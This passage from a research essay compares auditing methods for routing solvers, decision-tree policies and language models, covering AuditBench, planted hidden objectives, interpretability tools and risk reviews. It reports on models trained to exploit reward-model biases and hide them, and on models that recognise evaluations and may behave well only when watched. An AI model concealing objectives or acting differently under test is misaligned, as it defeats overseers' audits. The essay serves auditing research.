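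Missing information is easier to notice in a decision tree, which makes each choice through a series of simple tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a tree that decides whether a bank should approve a loan. It refuses anyone who already has a loan, then anyone whose balance is below 10,354.5, then anyone aged 26.5 or under. A reader can see that the tree does not use income.

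Marton's method, SYMPOL, trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. In a case study on the grid world DistShift, the tree showed that the policy had learned the wrong goal, and retraining on more varied layouts corrected it. Varying the coin's position corrected a similar problem in CoinRun.

The tree has an advantage over the readable program copies of POMO and LEHD because it is the policy itself. A flaw found in a copy may not explain the original solver's failure, as with POMO on maps shaped like a narrow band.

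Trees are much less suited to policies that work from images or text, as Marton acknowledges. An auditor can understand a test such as "is the balance below 10,354.5?" because the input already has a meaning, but would learn very little from a test on one pixel of a CoinRun screen. Large trees are also hard to read. SYMPOL is therefore an option for some small control problems, but it can't replace tools for auditing neural networks.

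### Language models with planted objectives

Researchers often test audits of language models by planting a problem and seeing whether auditors can find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model (the network that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then tried to discover the objective using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded, but the one without access to the training data failed. The experiment is therefore little evidence that interpretability tools would have been enough on their own.

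A newer tool seems to reduce this dependence on training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Auditing agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than baselines did, and could succeed without that model's training data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the reported cases with other methods.

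*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this kind. It gave versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Each model learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrate it or from invented documents that describe it, and was trained not to confess by one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

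The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, many generated prompts | 58.0 |
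| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Completing an answer that the auditor began, many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Summaries of conversations from the automated tester Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, and they depend on a separate language model that generates many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the benefit came from trying more inputs.

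Tools that read or alter activations helped less. Five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Continuing plain text worked in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, but its advantage on the conversation-trained models was modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training against confessing. The document-trained models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, which may make that behaviour easier to elicit. A model that learns an objective by accident is unlikely to have been trained on a description of it, so the lower success rates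 on the conversation-trained models may better indicate how well real audits would work.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. It sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might therefore benefit more from the same tools.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A more capable auditor did not benefit in a later test on natural behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected responses from language models and investigated them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.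 When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A second language model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The edit counted as a change if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as no change if the difference was at most 15 points. The predictor could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

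None of the tools improved the predictions overall. This was true for two target models and for predictors, including Claude Opus 4.8, from three developers. The tools improved some predictions but misled the predictor on others.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never said that one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included such a link in only 0.6% of cases. Linear probes on routing solvers also don't show whether a feature causes a behaviour.

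The test excluded interventions, which alter a model's activations, because they could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Its results therefore don't count against interventions, which provided the best evidence about LEHD's look-ahead.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source not used in training. But an auditor who relied on these predictions would have to trust the model's reports about itself, which is risky if the audit is meant to detect concealment.

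### Auditing practice in late 2026

Developers have become less ambitious about fully explaining their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team is moving from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better and now supports monitors that Anthropic uses. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

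These tools are increasingly needed because behaviour and written reasoning are becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team expected. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

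Audits of the most capable models still rely on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely in its models. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how the current models were trained and an alignment assessment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

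Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. The risk therefore needs to be reassessed whenever the models improve.

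The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. According to METR, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### How far the comparison with routing holds

Routing solvers and language models can both get good results on familiar inputs by following the wrong rule. Gemma's mistake is a small example. In most code, parameters called `max` and `min` probably set the limits of a range, so trusting the names and tracing the arithmetic usually give the same answer. In this script they gave different answers, much as the two bracket rules did on unfamiliar strings. In both cases, researchers identified the rule by changing an input so that the two candidate rules would produce different behaviour.

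Language models resemble POMO less in their training. POMO trained on one kind of map, whereas a language model trains on an enormous variety of text. The language model's later training in how to behave covers fewer situations, but nobody can describe the limits of that training as precisely as "100 cities, scattered uniformly", so it is difficult to say when the model is out of distribution.

Failure is also much easier to measure in routing, where the optimality gap is easy to compute. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether language models might try to undermine human control. A model's good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on them.

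A routing solver's input also doesn't show whether it is being tested. The solver receives coordinates and perhaps demands, and with greedy decoding it returns the same tour for the same map in a test as in real use. A language model, by contrast, may behave differently if it suspects a test. In the evaluations described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

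Considering the possibility does not mean that the model changed its behaviour. But an invented worst case shows how much this could weaken an audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use, and such a model would pass the audit 20% of the time if it didn't recognize the test. A good model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is bad is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

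Now suppose a bad model recognizes the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.968, and the chance that a model that passed is bad becomes

0.1 × 0.968 / (0.1 × 0.968 + 0.9) = 9.7%

We have learned almost nothing from the audit, so a tool that reads a model's internals could be valuable even if it performs worse than behavioural tests in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a tool to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Auditors can't practise finding such unstated beliefs on routing solvers.

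If an auditing method can't predict failures in a small routing network, that is a reason to doubt its general claims, but the method might still work on language models. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, about 50,000 times as many as a routing network with 1.3 million, which could make its failures harder to predict. But nobody has a vocabulary for what the activations of a routing network like POMO mean, whereas language models represent some concepts that people can put into words, and auditing tools can use those concepts.

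### Changes an auditor could make

These results most directly suggest listing the features that always occurred together in training, then separating them one at a time. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, and renaming two parameters exposed Gemma's shortcut. Tests that change several features at once are harder to interpret. The size of each change also matters, as POMO's failure on narrow stripes of customers showed.

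An auditor who suspects that a network lacks a concept can learn more from two probes, one trained on the screen and one on the network's activations, than from either alone. Suppose the coin's position varies across levels. If a probe can find the coin from the screen but not from the activations, the information has been lost or become hard to extract inside the network. If both probes fail, they may be too weak. Trinh and colleagues made a similar comparison with the two policies they trained on moved-coin levels.

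Internal tools also need to be compared with a baseline that has the same budget. The random trigger in CoinRun and the conversation-only predictor in the study by Karvonen and colleagues both changed how impressive the internal methods looked. For an audit of a language model, a fair baseline would be the same auditor using its time and computation to try more varied prompts, since that worked best in AuditBench.

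Auditors should also combine different behavioural tests, because one can reveal behaviours that another misses. In AuditBench, the auditor with Petri's summaries found a model's tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. It found a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. Petri has the lower average success rate, but an auditor who dropped it for that reason would miss some behaviours more often.

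Before relying on their tools, auditors should test them on natural failures as well as planted ones. Routing solvers could be useful for this because their failures arise from ordinary training and anyone can easily check a prediction about them. Researchers could give an auditing agent a solver's weights and its results on familiar maps, ask it to predict which new maps the solver will do poorly on, and then run the solver on the new maps to check.

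After a policy fails, its internals can be more useful for repairing it, as they were with the Sokoban network. But repairs need to be tested under several shifts, because a change that helps under one can hurt under another, as the strongest sparsity penalty on LEHD did.
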